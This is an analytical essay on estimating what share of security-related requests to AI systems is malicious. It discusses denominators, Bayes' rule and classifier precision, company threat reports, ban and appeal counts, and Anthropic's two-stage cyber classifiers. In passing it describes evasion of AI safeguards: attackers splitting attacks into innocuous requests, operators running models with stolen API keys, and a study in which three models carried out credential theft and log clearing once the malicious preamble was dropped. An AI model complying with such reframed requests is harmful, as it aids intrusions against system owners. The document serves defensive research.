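# Estimating how much security-related AI use is malicious

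## Base rates, intent and what counts as a security request

People use AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to write and repair code, look for weaknesses in software, analyze malware and defend networks. Some of these people are attackers. A security-related request is a request to an AI system about attacking, defending, testing or understanding computer systems. The base rate of malicious use is the share of a stated population (requests, sessions, accounts or people) that is malicious, before anyone examines a particular case. No company or research group appears to have published this rate for security-related requests, and the available evidence is indirect. The terms need to be defined first because different definitions can produce estimates a hundred times apart from the same facts.

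AI companies act on some assumption about what share of security requests is malicious, whether or not they write it down. That assumption informs how they train classifiers (automated systems that flag requests that look dangerous), what they do with flagged requests, and who gets the strongest models with fewer restrictions. A broad block stops a good deal of harm for each defender it obstructs if attackers send one security request in five, but if they send one in ten thousand, nearly everyone it affects is a defender.

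Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how the company wants its model Claude to behave, uses a thought experiment in which 1,000 different users send the same message. Claude usually cannot verify what any of them claims, so its answer works as a policy towards all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. Others are fine even if most of the people asking are malicious, because those people can do little damage or because everyone else benefits a lot. The base rate therefore matters mainly for tasks between these extremes, which seem to include a large part of security work.

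### Requests, sessions, accounts and people

A request is one message to the system, and a session is the series of requests in one conversation or coding job. An account is what a company bills and can ban. A person may hold several accounts or share one with colleagues.

Suppose that 1% of accounts are malicious and that each of them sends ten times as many requests as a legitimate account. Out of 100 accounts, the single attacker sends 10 requests for every one that each of the other 99 sends. That makes 10 out of 109, so about 9% of requests are malicious. In general, if a share p of accounts is malicious and a malicious account sends k times as many requests as a legitimate one, then

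malicious share of requests = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If attackers visit rarely and make few requests, so that k = 0.1, the same 1% of accounts produces only 0.1% of requests. The share also changes when we count people instead of accounts. If each attacker runs five accounts and each legitimate user has one, 1% of accounts belongs to about 0.2% of people.

Deciding which of an attacker's requests are malicious is harder. In a case study of a Korean-language malware operation, OpenAI listed requests about browser extensions, cryptocurrency programming and a sample privacy policy for an app store. The company wrote that many of them could have come from legitimate projects. If only a fifth of what malicious accounts send looks harmful, counting requests by appearance lowers the 9% above to just under 2%. Counting by purpose leaves it at 9%, because a privacy policy that helps to disguise malware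 is part of the operation. Since intent is a matter of purpose, a base rate should be counted by purpose, but a system that receives only single requests cannot do this.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discusses request segmentation, in which an attacker splits a complex attack into small requests that each contribute little. Its example is GTG-1002, an espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. A reviewer who reads a whole session or account history may recognise an attack that isn't apparent from any single request. The measured share of malicious use can therefore be higher when the unit is a session or account rather than a request, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

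Different kinds of evidence also come in different units. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, while a classifier typically marks requests or sessions. Dividing a count of accounts by a count of requests or sessions does not give a meaningful rate.

### Malicious as a share of what?

In a hypothetical month, a company handles 10 million requests. Of these, 500,000 concern security, and 50,000 of those ask for high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. Attackers send 5,000 of the security requests, half of them high-risk. The malicious share is then 0.05% of all traffic, 1% of security traffic and 5% of high-risk traffic. All three figures are correct, so a reader learns very little from any of them without knowing its denominator.

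Someone also has to decide which requests count as security-related. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to tell different activities apart, and in July 2026 it published a list of those activities in four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware development; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
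| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; privilege escalation | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Deploying patches; analysing logs; reverse engineering malware | Allow |

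Dual use means useful for both attack and defence, so content alone does not show intent. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner commissions to find its weak points. Privilege escalation means going from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. The many blocks in the low-risk row come from what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a deliberate safety margin, so they are weak evidence of how many of those users are attackers.

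These categories classify activities, with almost no regard for the requester's intent. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software and moving data out of a network, but it prohibits them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. An attacker's request for help with debugging or information about historical vulnerabilities, meanwhile, counts as benign. For the high-risk category, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The share of traffic in the prohibited category is therefore a poor estimate of the malicious share, and can be too high or too low.

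The estimate also depends on which requests count as security-related. Anthropic leaves fraud without malware, captcha solving, game cheating and cryptocurrency wallet theft outside the scope of these classifiers, so some clearly malicious requests may never be counted. The benign row includes debugging, secure coding and general IT administration. An analyst who counts all of that as "security-related traffic" includes a large part of ordinary programming, which alone will make the malicious share look tiny.

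Anthropic classes vulnerability finding as high-risk if other widely available models could not find the flaw, and as low-risk if they could. As those models improve, the same request from the same person moves from high-risk to low-risk. A figure for "high-risk dual-use traffic" from July 2026 and one from a year later would therefore not describe the same population.

### Intent and what stands in for it

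Malicious intent is the aim of harming systems, entering them or taking data without authorisation. No dataset records a person's intent directly, and the things datasets do record overlap with it only in part.

A policy violation is a breach of the provider's rules. Most attackers commit one, but a user can also commit one without attacking anyone. For example, OpenAI's terms for Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite, forbid a security firm with special access to a model from passing that access on to its own customers.

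Whether output is harmful depends on the text or code, not on the user's intent. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who plays with an AI coding tool and inadvertently creates a wormable exploit, one that can spread from machine to machine unaided. The code is dangerous even though the user meant no harm. They compare this user with an actor who has explicit malicious intent and builds working malware that has no known victims. In a base rate of malicious use, the first user counts as legitimate and the second as malicious.

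Guru and colleagues instead set out to rank the cases that most deserve defenders' attention. They score an actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact separately, then add the scores. Multiplying them would reduce a case's total to zero if any one element were missing. Adding suits their purpose, but it means that a high risk score doesn't measure how likely malice is.

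Authorisation is permission from whoever controls the target system. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse treats it separately from intent, and prohibits dual-use activity "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A tester who has permission to attack one server and goes on to attack another has exceeded their authorisation, but may have done so without malice, by reading the contract carelessly.

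The definition of intent does settle some mixed cases, though not always comfortably:

- A student who attacks a practice machine on a course has permission, and is legitimate however alarming the requests look.
- A curious amateur who wants to get into a neighbour's router just to see whether it works aims to enter a system without authorisation. That counts as malicious, even with no wish to hurt anyone.
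- Bug hunters, who look for flaws in other people's software and report them for money or credit, fall on both sides. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the safeguards for users who have proved who they are, covers independent bug bounty research within the rules of the bounty programme concerned. A hunter who breaks into a company that never invited anyone may sincerely want to help, and has still broken in.

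Many sessions will end before the user's intent is clear, so a careful count needs a third category for unclear sessions, alongside malicious and benign. If a reviewer reads 1,000 sessions and finds 10 plainly malicious and 30 unclear, the malicious share of that sample is between 1% and 4%. In a case like this, how the unclear sessions are counted affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

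All this would matter little if requests revealed intent, but Linder and colleagues argue that in general nobody can reliably deduce it from the request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives perhaps the plainest example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to patch a program or from someone preparing to break into it. Even a match with a known attack technique is weak evidence of malicious intent, because MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of such techniques, includes many things that administrators do routinely, such as making a script start when a user logs in.

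A user's stated purpose is not enough to establish whether a request is malicious. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and clear the logs, and varied only the preamble to the request. All three models refused when the preamble was openly malicious and complied when it was not. The researchers conclude that a refusal policy should depend on a request's technical content and ignore what users say about themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by contrast, states that even unverified reasons make a benign or malicious reading more or less likely.

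The second view seems better for estimating a base rate, with the addition that stated bad intent is stronger evidence than stated good intent. A claim that a test is authorised lowers the probability of malice only a little, because anyone can type it, whereas a stated plan to steal raises it a lot, because few defenders would write that. Anthropic's verification programme similarly bars even its most trusted users from making "any request with stated malicious intent".

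Rarity is a weaker clue. Linder and colleagues note that attackers' requests are often unusual, but so is plenty of legitimate work, like installing a new security certificate once a year. Better evidence sometimes comes from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of accounts trying to build malware, linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups through posts the users made in a Telegram channel.

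### From a flag to a probability

The likelihood ratio puts clues of different strengths on a common scale. It is the rate at which a clue occurs among malicious cases divided by the rate among legitimate ones. A clue with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Linder and colleagues come close to this idea when they suggest, as a future extension, that the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more than the frequency of defensive use.

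For a classifier, the evidence is the flag, and two rates describe how the classifier behaves. Recall is the share of malicious cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Recall divided by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag. Neither rate answers the question that a provider actually faces, which is how likely a flagged case is to be malicious. The answer to that is precision, the share of flagged cases that are malicious, and it depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the connection. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

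precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the malicious cases the classifier flags, and the denominator is everything it flags. The same rule is shorter when written in odds, the ratio of malicious to legitimate cases. The odds after a flag equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

If a classifier for malicious security sessions has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, which seems like strong evidence.

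| Base rate | Malicious sessions | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but a provider that blocks every flagged session is right about five times in six at a base rate of 10% and only about once in 22 at 0.1%. The odds form gives the same results quickly. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 47.5 brings them to a little under 1 to 2.

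Higher recall barely improves precision when attackers are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, perfect recall would raise precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%, because almost all the flags come from the 999,000 legitimate sessions. Halving the false positive rate to 1% would nearly double precision, to 8.7%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate.

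The table also shows why the flag rate is a bad estimate of the base rate. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a classifier marks as malicious, rightly or wrongly. The classifier flags 2.9% of sessions when 1% are malicious and 2.1% when 0.1% are. A tenfold change in the number of malicious sessions therefore moves the flag rate by less than a percentage point, and with no malicious sessions it would still be 2%.

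This argument entered computer security through work on intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in computers' activity logs. Stefan Axelsson published a short conference version in 1999 and the full version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive test. Axelsson introduces it with a medical example. In it, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick people.

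He then imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, which still sounds low, only about 2% are genuine. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what such a system can do. He adds that a security officer who keeps finding nothing behind the alarms soon stops checking them.

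*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate argument to users. Hackers are such a small share of users that the person behind an alarm may be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker, even when the detector is good. Acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring them all makes the system useless.

How far Axelsson's result applies to AI systems depends on which requests are counted, because it needs a very small base rate. Malicious security requests are almost certainly a small enough share of a popular chatbot's total traffic. They may be a larger share of requests for working exploits from unverified accounts, where a flag could be much more likely to be correct. Axelsson also had in mind an officer who reads alarms and can dismiss them, whereas a classifier that blocks automatically stops a legitimate user with each false alarm.

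Axelsson called his basic probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them. He also admitted that he had partly avoided what he called the unit of analysis problem by fixing the unit at ten records. His hypothetical installation has a couple of dozen users. If one of them were the intruder, the base rate per user would be about 4%, about two thousand times the rate per record.

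## What AI companies' threat reports count

Axelsson wanted measurements to replace his guesses about how common attacks are. An obvious place to look is AI companies' threat reports, which describe misuse that a company found on its own service and stopped. They contain a lot of detail about what attackers do with AI, and some include counts. But a count of attackers is only the numerator of the malicious share, and a case has to pass several filters before anyone counts it.

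### How a case gets into a report

Threat reports can only include activity that a person or system has noticed. Guru and colleagues found the accounts in their study through Anthropic's automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team. Other cases start with a tip. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. One of the influence campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) came to light through All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

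Attackers who trigger no classifier and are not reported by outsiders are missing from every later count. Some must be hard to spot, because much of what they ask is ordinary. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. Blatant requests can also go uncounted. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 report that its model refuses nearly all openly malicious requests, and CyberScoop noted that investigators therefore often have to sift through a "gray zone" of dual-use ones. Someone who asks for ransomware, gets a refusal and leaves has made a malicious request, but will probably never be recorded as a case.

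Investigators then work out which accounts belong together and what their users wanted. This step tends to exclude sessions that end before their purpose is clear. It can also change the unit being counted from accounts to operators, as when OpenAI linked a set of accounts used to build malware to one Russian-speaking operator.

Anthropic usually bans users it catches breaking its rules, but it may instead warn or suspend them, so a count of bans leaves out some of the people it caught. The count also includes some people who broke a rule without meaning harm.

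The last filter is the choice of what to publish. Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and warns in the introduction that they "aren't typical misuse". That choice makes sense for a document meant to warn defenders, who gain little from reading about yet another crude phishing page, but it means that readers can't infer the mix of actual cases from the published ones.

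A case's inclusion in a threat report doesn't establish that the user was malicious. The same report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) points out that the people involved were working scientists and that Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm.

### The 832 accounts

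The most useful count for hacking is probably the one by Guru and colleagues. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These were the accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to map the activity onto the ATT&CK catalogue, so they are neither all of the banned accounts nor a random sample of them.

Anthropic wrote a summary of what each account had done, and the researchers extracted attack techniques from the summaries. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, or about 17 observations per account. Each observation is a technique that appears in a summary, and could represent one request or several hundred. A longer summary of the same behaviour would also produce more observations.

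| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique for evading defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others in the network) | 6.5% |

The selection rule probably affects these shares. Suppose Anthropic banned 2,000 accounts, half for long malware projects and half for one or two requests for a phishing page. If 60% of the malware accounts and 20% of the phishing accounts left enough detail to map, the study would contain 600 malware accounts and 200 phishing accounts. Malware would make up 75% of the sample but only 50% of the bans. The distortion in the real study may be smaller, but its median account used 16 techniques, which is what one would expect if the rule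 had excluded accounts with little activity.

The 67.3% figure alone doesn't show what share of people who ask for malware-like code are attackers. That share also depends on how many legitimate researchers write similar code to test defences, and Guru and colleagues had no legitimate group for comparison because they studied only banned accounts. If 2% of legitimate security accounts did such work, the likelihood ratio would be about 34, and if 20% did, it would be a little over 3.

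The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a poor guide to how skilled or dangerous they are. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002, the espionage operation of November 2025, used 30, which is comparable to many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had built software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

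### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues' AI Risk Enablement Score is additive and runs from 0 to 100. They calculated it using Anthropic's safety classifiers and threat intelligence from inside and outside the company.

The score is the sum of three parts, so it can be high even without clear malicious intent. Suppose each part is worth up to a third of the total. The inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading exploit might get 0 points for threat profile, 25 for the model's contribution and 25 for potential impact. The total of 50 would be slightly above the study's mean of 46.8. The researchers want to find such cases so that Anthropic can add safeguards, but a count of "medium-risk or higher" accounts would count this legitimate user along with the attackers.

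The score at least seems stable. When the researchers left out the actor's technical skill, the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the ranking does not depend much on that one ingredient.

The share of accounts that scored medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the study's first six months to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also see more attackers asking for help inside networks they have already entered.

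Better detection could explain the whole rise in the higher-risk share only if the chance of catching a higher-risk attacker, relative to a low-risk one, grew about two and a half times. Suppose that 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers were active in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught and documented 200 of the low-risk group and 100 of the higher-risk group in the first half, the higher-risk share would be 33%. If it caught 200 low-risk attackers again in the second half but 255 higher-risk ones, the share would be 56%, even though attackers' behaviour hadn't changed. That would be a large improvement in detection for six months. A smaller improvement together with a real change in behaviour seems more likely, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate the two.

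The problem will get worse in any repeat of the study. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. Once that happens, high-scoring accounts should make up a larger share of bans even if attackers don't change their behavior.

The researchers also say the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their evidence is mostly the rise in the higher-risk share, which doesn't establish that. If bans had fallen from 500 in the first half to 332 in the second, the same percentages would give 168 higher-risk accounts in the first half and 186 in the second, even though the total fell by a third.

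### Stolen keys and paid bounties

All of this assumes that an account belongs to the person using it. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used someone else's account through a stolen API key, a secret code that lets a program use an AI service and bills the customer it was issued to.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and rotated among those that worked, so that the malicious requests blended in with the real owners' traffic. Using only stolen keys, the hacktivist ran the campaign for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

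A count of malicious accounts works badly when an account has both legitimate and malicious use, as it can after a key is stolen. If a company sends 98,000 legitimate requests in a month and a thief using its key sends 2,000, then 2% of the account's requests are malicious. Banning the account would add a victim to the count, while leaving it active would omit the attacker. A count of requests could include the thief's 2,000, provided that someone could distinguish them from the company's.

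Errors in the opposite direction can be far larger. The Next Web reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. The alleged aim was distillation, the covert use of one model's answers to train another, which is not hacking in the usual sense. Even so, one organisation allegedly used more than six times as many accounts as the whole study of cyber misuse covered, with only about 55 requests per account. Google's researchers have also seen attackers automate sign-ups and move from account to account to exploit free trials. Demand for stolen accounts seems to be growing too. SecurityBrief US, reporting on a later Google study, writes that average underground prices for AI-related credentials more than doubled in 2026.

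Another difficulty is that the same person may both report security flaws for pay and exploit them. On HackerOne, companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Another criminal linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 there from two of the companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. The attacker also appeared to collect other people's bounty submissions for information on targets.

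A record of paid bounties is probably still good evidence that somebody is a legitimate researcher, since most people with such a record are unlikely to be extortionists, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The case also shows that investigators cannot sort accounts into legitimate and malicious groups by the work they contain. The same person may look for a flaw under a bounty programme's rules one day and use it for extortion the next, and an investigator who saw only the first session would have no reason to object.

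An ordinary career in security doesn't rule out malice either. Anthropic identified two operators of another espionage campaign as computing undergraduates in China. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job at another.

### What the other companies count

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network can be one person with a few accounts or an office full of staff, and the total covers scams and political influence as well as hacking. OpenAI's more recent reports are about influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two "clusters" of banned accounts without giving the number of accounts in either, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations. A threat report's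 contents depend heavily on the subject chosen for it, so the absence of hacking from these reports is not evidence that hackers have stopped using ChatGPT.

The October 2025 report includes something close to a base rate, though for scams. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than others use it to run them. At three to one, scammers would account for a quarter of these two uses combined, and for more at any lower ratio. OpenAI also saw people checking possible scams millions of times a month. Together, these figures imply that scammers use ChatGPT at least hundreds of thousands of times a month, a volume that a list of 40 networks doesn't show. There is no good reason to apply the ratio to hacking, where the defenders are mostly professionals and developers, but it shows that a company can estimate both malicious and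 defensive use when it wants to.

Google's reports cover a wider range of activity. The May edition draws on Gemini, Google's own research and Mandiant, the Google business that helps organisations after a break-in, so it includes attacks made with other companies' models. In one case criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and Google's analysts concluded that an AI model had helped to produce it, though probably not Gemini. Their evidence of AI involvement was that the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The latest edition, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published in November 2026, again covers both Gemini and other companies' tools. A case in these reports may therefore be an account, a piece of malware or a security incident, and only the first could be included in a count of Gemini accounts.

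Even with a wider view, companies' findings can differ. SiliconANGLE reports that Google, in a study of the second quarter of 2026, had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Anthropic's September report describes attacks that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. The companies may define autonomy differently, since Anthropic adds that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. They may also have been watching different attackers.

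One operation can appear in two companies' publications. Anthropic's report describes Russian spies who hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to put malware on guests' devices. Microsoft Threat Intelligence had already written about this method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic lists the case under an actor who misused Claude, while Microsoft's name refers to a way of stealing data and delivering malware. Adding the two companies' cases together would count these attackers twice.

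Double counting is likely across AI companies' reports as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. Someone who plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's can appear in both companies' reports or in neither.

| Publisher | What it counts | Figure | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
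| Guru and colleagues | Accounts | 832 | Cyber bans with enough detail, March 2025 to March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Networks | More than 40 | All kinds of misuse, February 2024 to October 2025 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Actors, malware and incidents | Individual cases | Misuse of Gemini and of other companies' models |
| Microsoft | A method of attack | One named method | Hotel Wi-Fi attacks described in July 2026 |

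### Totals of banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes a much larger number, the total accounts it banned, which was 11.4 million between January and June 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The total covers breaches of any Anthropic policy, including the rule about which countries may use its products, so it could include many accounts whose only violation was signing up from an unsupported country. OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish a comparable total.

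Earlier totals were far lower. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of that year, and its *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. The nearly eightfold jump in 2026 does not show that the number of attackers rose eightfold. Ten operations the size of the one attributed to Moonshot would add more than 50,000 accounts, and a campaign against sign-ups from unsupported countries could add millions.

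The 832 accounts equal about 0.04% of the 2.14 million that Anthropic banned in 2025, although the two periods differ by a couple of months. This share gives an idea of how small a part of the company's enforcement a published study can cover. It isn't an estimate of how many bans concern hacking, because the study left out an unstated number of cyber bans that lacked detail.

The appeals are more informative because they give some indication of how often bans are wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate could be between these two figures or outside them, because many wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers make mistakes. The error rate is probably lower for the 832 accounts, because Anthropic had a detailed record of what each one did.

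### What a ban count can bound

If a million accounts used Claude for security work during the year of the study, the 832 banned accounts would be 0.08% of them. If the bans were correct, the real share of malicious accounts would be higher, because the study excluded some cyber bans and Anthropic will have missed some attackers.

Mistaken bans would barely change this floor. Even if 11% of the 832 bans were mistakes, about 740 would remain, and the floor would fall from 0.08% to 0.07%. The floor depends far more on the total number of security accounts, and the one million used here is hypothetical. With 100,000 accounts the floor would be 0.8%, and with ten million it would be 0.008%. To get a real number, Anthropic would have to decide which accounts are used for security work and then count them.

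Because the 832 bans took place over twelve months, the denominator also has to include every account that did security work at any time in those months. Companies often count monthly active users instead. If the bans were spread evenly and each attacker was active for a month before being banned, only about 70 of the 832 would have been active at any one time. Out of a million accounts active in a given month, that is 0.007%, less than a tenth of the yearly figure. Dividing a year of bans by a month of users would give a "floor" that could well be higher than the true rate.

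These numbers don't set an upper limit on the malicious share. If Anthropic documented half of all malicious accounts, the share in the hypothetical million would be about 0.17%, and if it documented one in a hundred, the share would be about 8%. The company would have published the same 832 cases either way. The ban total of 11.4 million doesn't set a limit either, because it leaves out the attackers nobody caught.

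Converting the floor into a share of requests would also require knowing how many requests each attacker sends, which is another unknown. Google's researchers saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A hacktivist using stolen keys would increase the number of malicious requests but not the number of malicious accounts.

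## Samples of ordinary traffic and rates of blocked sessions

Unlike counts of bans, samples of ordinary traffic include people who used the service for ordinary security work, so they provide a denominator for calculating rates. Researchers have drawn several large samples, and Anthropic has reported how often its safeguards interrupt a session. None of these figures is the share of use that is malicious, but the changes in Anthropic's figures over the summer of 2026 give some indication of whose sessions were being interrupted.

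### How much AI use concerns security

The best-known study of ChatGPT traffic is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025). It used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million consumer conversations by topic, so that no researcher had to read them. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages. The study has no category for security, so a request to repair a login page would probably be grouped with a request to break into one. It also left out business accounts and the API, which many developers and security products use. Its data end in mid-2025, when coding agents did far less work than they do now.

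Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic built *Clio*, a tool in which a model summarises conversations, groups similar summaries and labels the groups. They tried it on a million Claude conversations. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that contain too few users. This makes rare uses hard to find, because a handful of people writing ransomware could be dropped from the results or placed in a large group about Python scripts.

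*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin, McCain et al., 2025), written for Anthropic's Economic Index, matched over four million conversations to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. About 37% matched computer and mathematical occupations. O*NET includes information security analysts, so this method could estimate the share of conversations that involve security tasks, but it would not identify their purpose.

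Zhao, Ren, Hessel and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website and published a million of the conversations as *WildChat*, which anyone can search for requests about malware. But the users had agreed to let the researchers collect and share what they typed, which a careful attacker would be unlikely to do.

Sample size is a problem even for studies this large. If one message in 100,000 were a malicious security request, a random sample of 1.1 million messages would contain about 11 of them. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a thousand would produce about 1,100 false positives, far outnumbering the malicious requests.

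The choice of definition can also greatly change the total number of security-related messages. OpenAI has said that people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. These people are defending themselves, but few analysts would call it security work. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or some 78 billion a month, so scam checks would be roughly one message in 5,000. They could still be a large part of security traffic. If 1% of programming messages concerned security, that would be about 33 million messages a month, and including the scam checks would raise the total by almost half. If 330,000 of those 33 million messages were malicious, including the scam checks would lower the malicious share from 1% to 0.7%.

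### Screening in two stages

Anthropic can find security traffic more directly because it screens all traffic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage system. In the first stage, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation), and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then assesses the escalated conversations, and the system combines its output with the probe's to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, a block leads to a fallback, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

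The probe detects a subject and the classifier detects potential harm, but neither detects intent. The usage studies don't include a figure for how much traffic concerns security. The escalation rate would be a fair first estimate, but the system card doesn't give it.

In a hypothetical sample of a million conversations, 40,000 concern security and 400 of those are malicious. The probe escalates 90% of the security conversations and, by mistake, 1% of the rest, for a total of 45,600. The classifier blocks a tenth of these. Anthropic would then see an escalation rate of 4.6%, which is close to the true security share of 4%, and a flag rate of 0.46%, which is more than ten times the 0.04% base rate of malicious conversations.

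The second stage also can't correct the first stage's misses. If the probe misses 40 of the 400 malicious conversations, the classifier never receives them. They would also be missing from any sample that Anthropic drew from escalated traffic.

The proportion of harmful cases in the classifier's training data cannot be used as a base rate, because the mix of cases is very different from that in ordinary traffic. Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules, added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most (ways of prompting a model around its safeguards), and then added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since those make large-scale abuse possible. This seems a sensible way to stop serious attacks.

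### Grading real sessions with a model

To find out how often the safeguards interrupt defenders, Anthropic sampled a general mixture of security-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It had a language model grade whether each session was purely defensive. Defensive work included secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. Anthropic then compared how often different models' safeguards blocked the sessions graded as purely defensive. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's.

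These block rates are estimates of the false positive rate. The grader has already removed every session that looks harmful or doubtful, so the rates would be the same however many attackers the original traffic contained. The share of sessions removed would be more informative about the base rate. If the grader judged 8,500 of 10,000 security sessions to be purely defensive, the other 1,500 would include every malicious session it had recognised. The malicious share would then be at most 15%, not counting attackers the grader had mistaken for defenders. Anthropic must have had such a count, but the system card gives only the block rates for the defensive group.

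The 15% in this example would be a loose limit, because the remaining sessions would also include penetration testers, students and bug hunters. Their absence from the defensive sample also affects the false positive rate. Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and it intends to block penetration testing on Fable 5.1. Blocking a tester with a signed contract therefore doesn't count as a false positive, even though the tester is a legitimate user.

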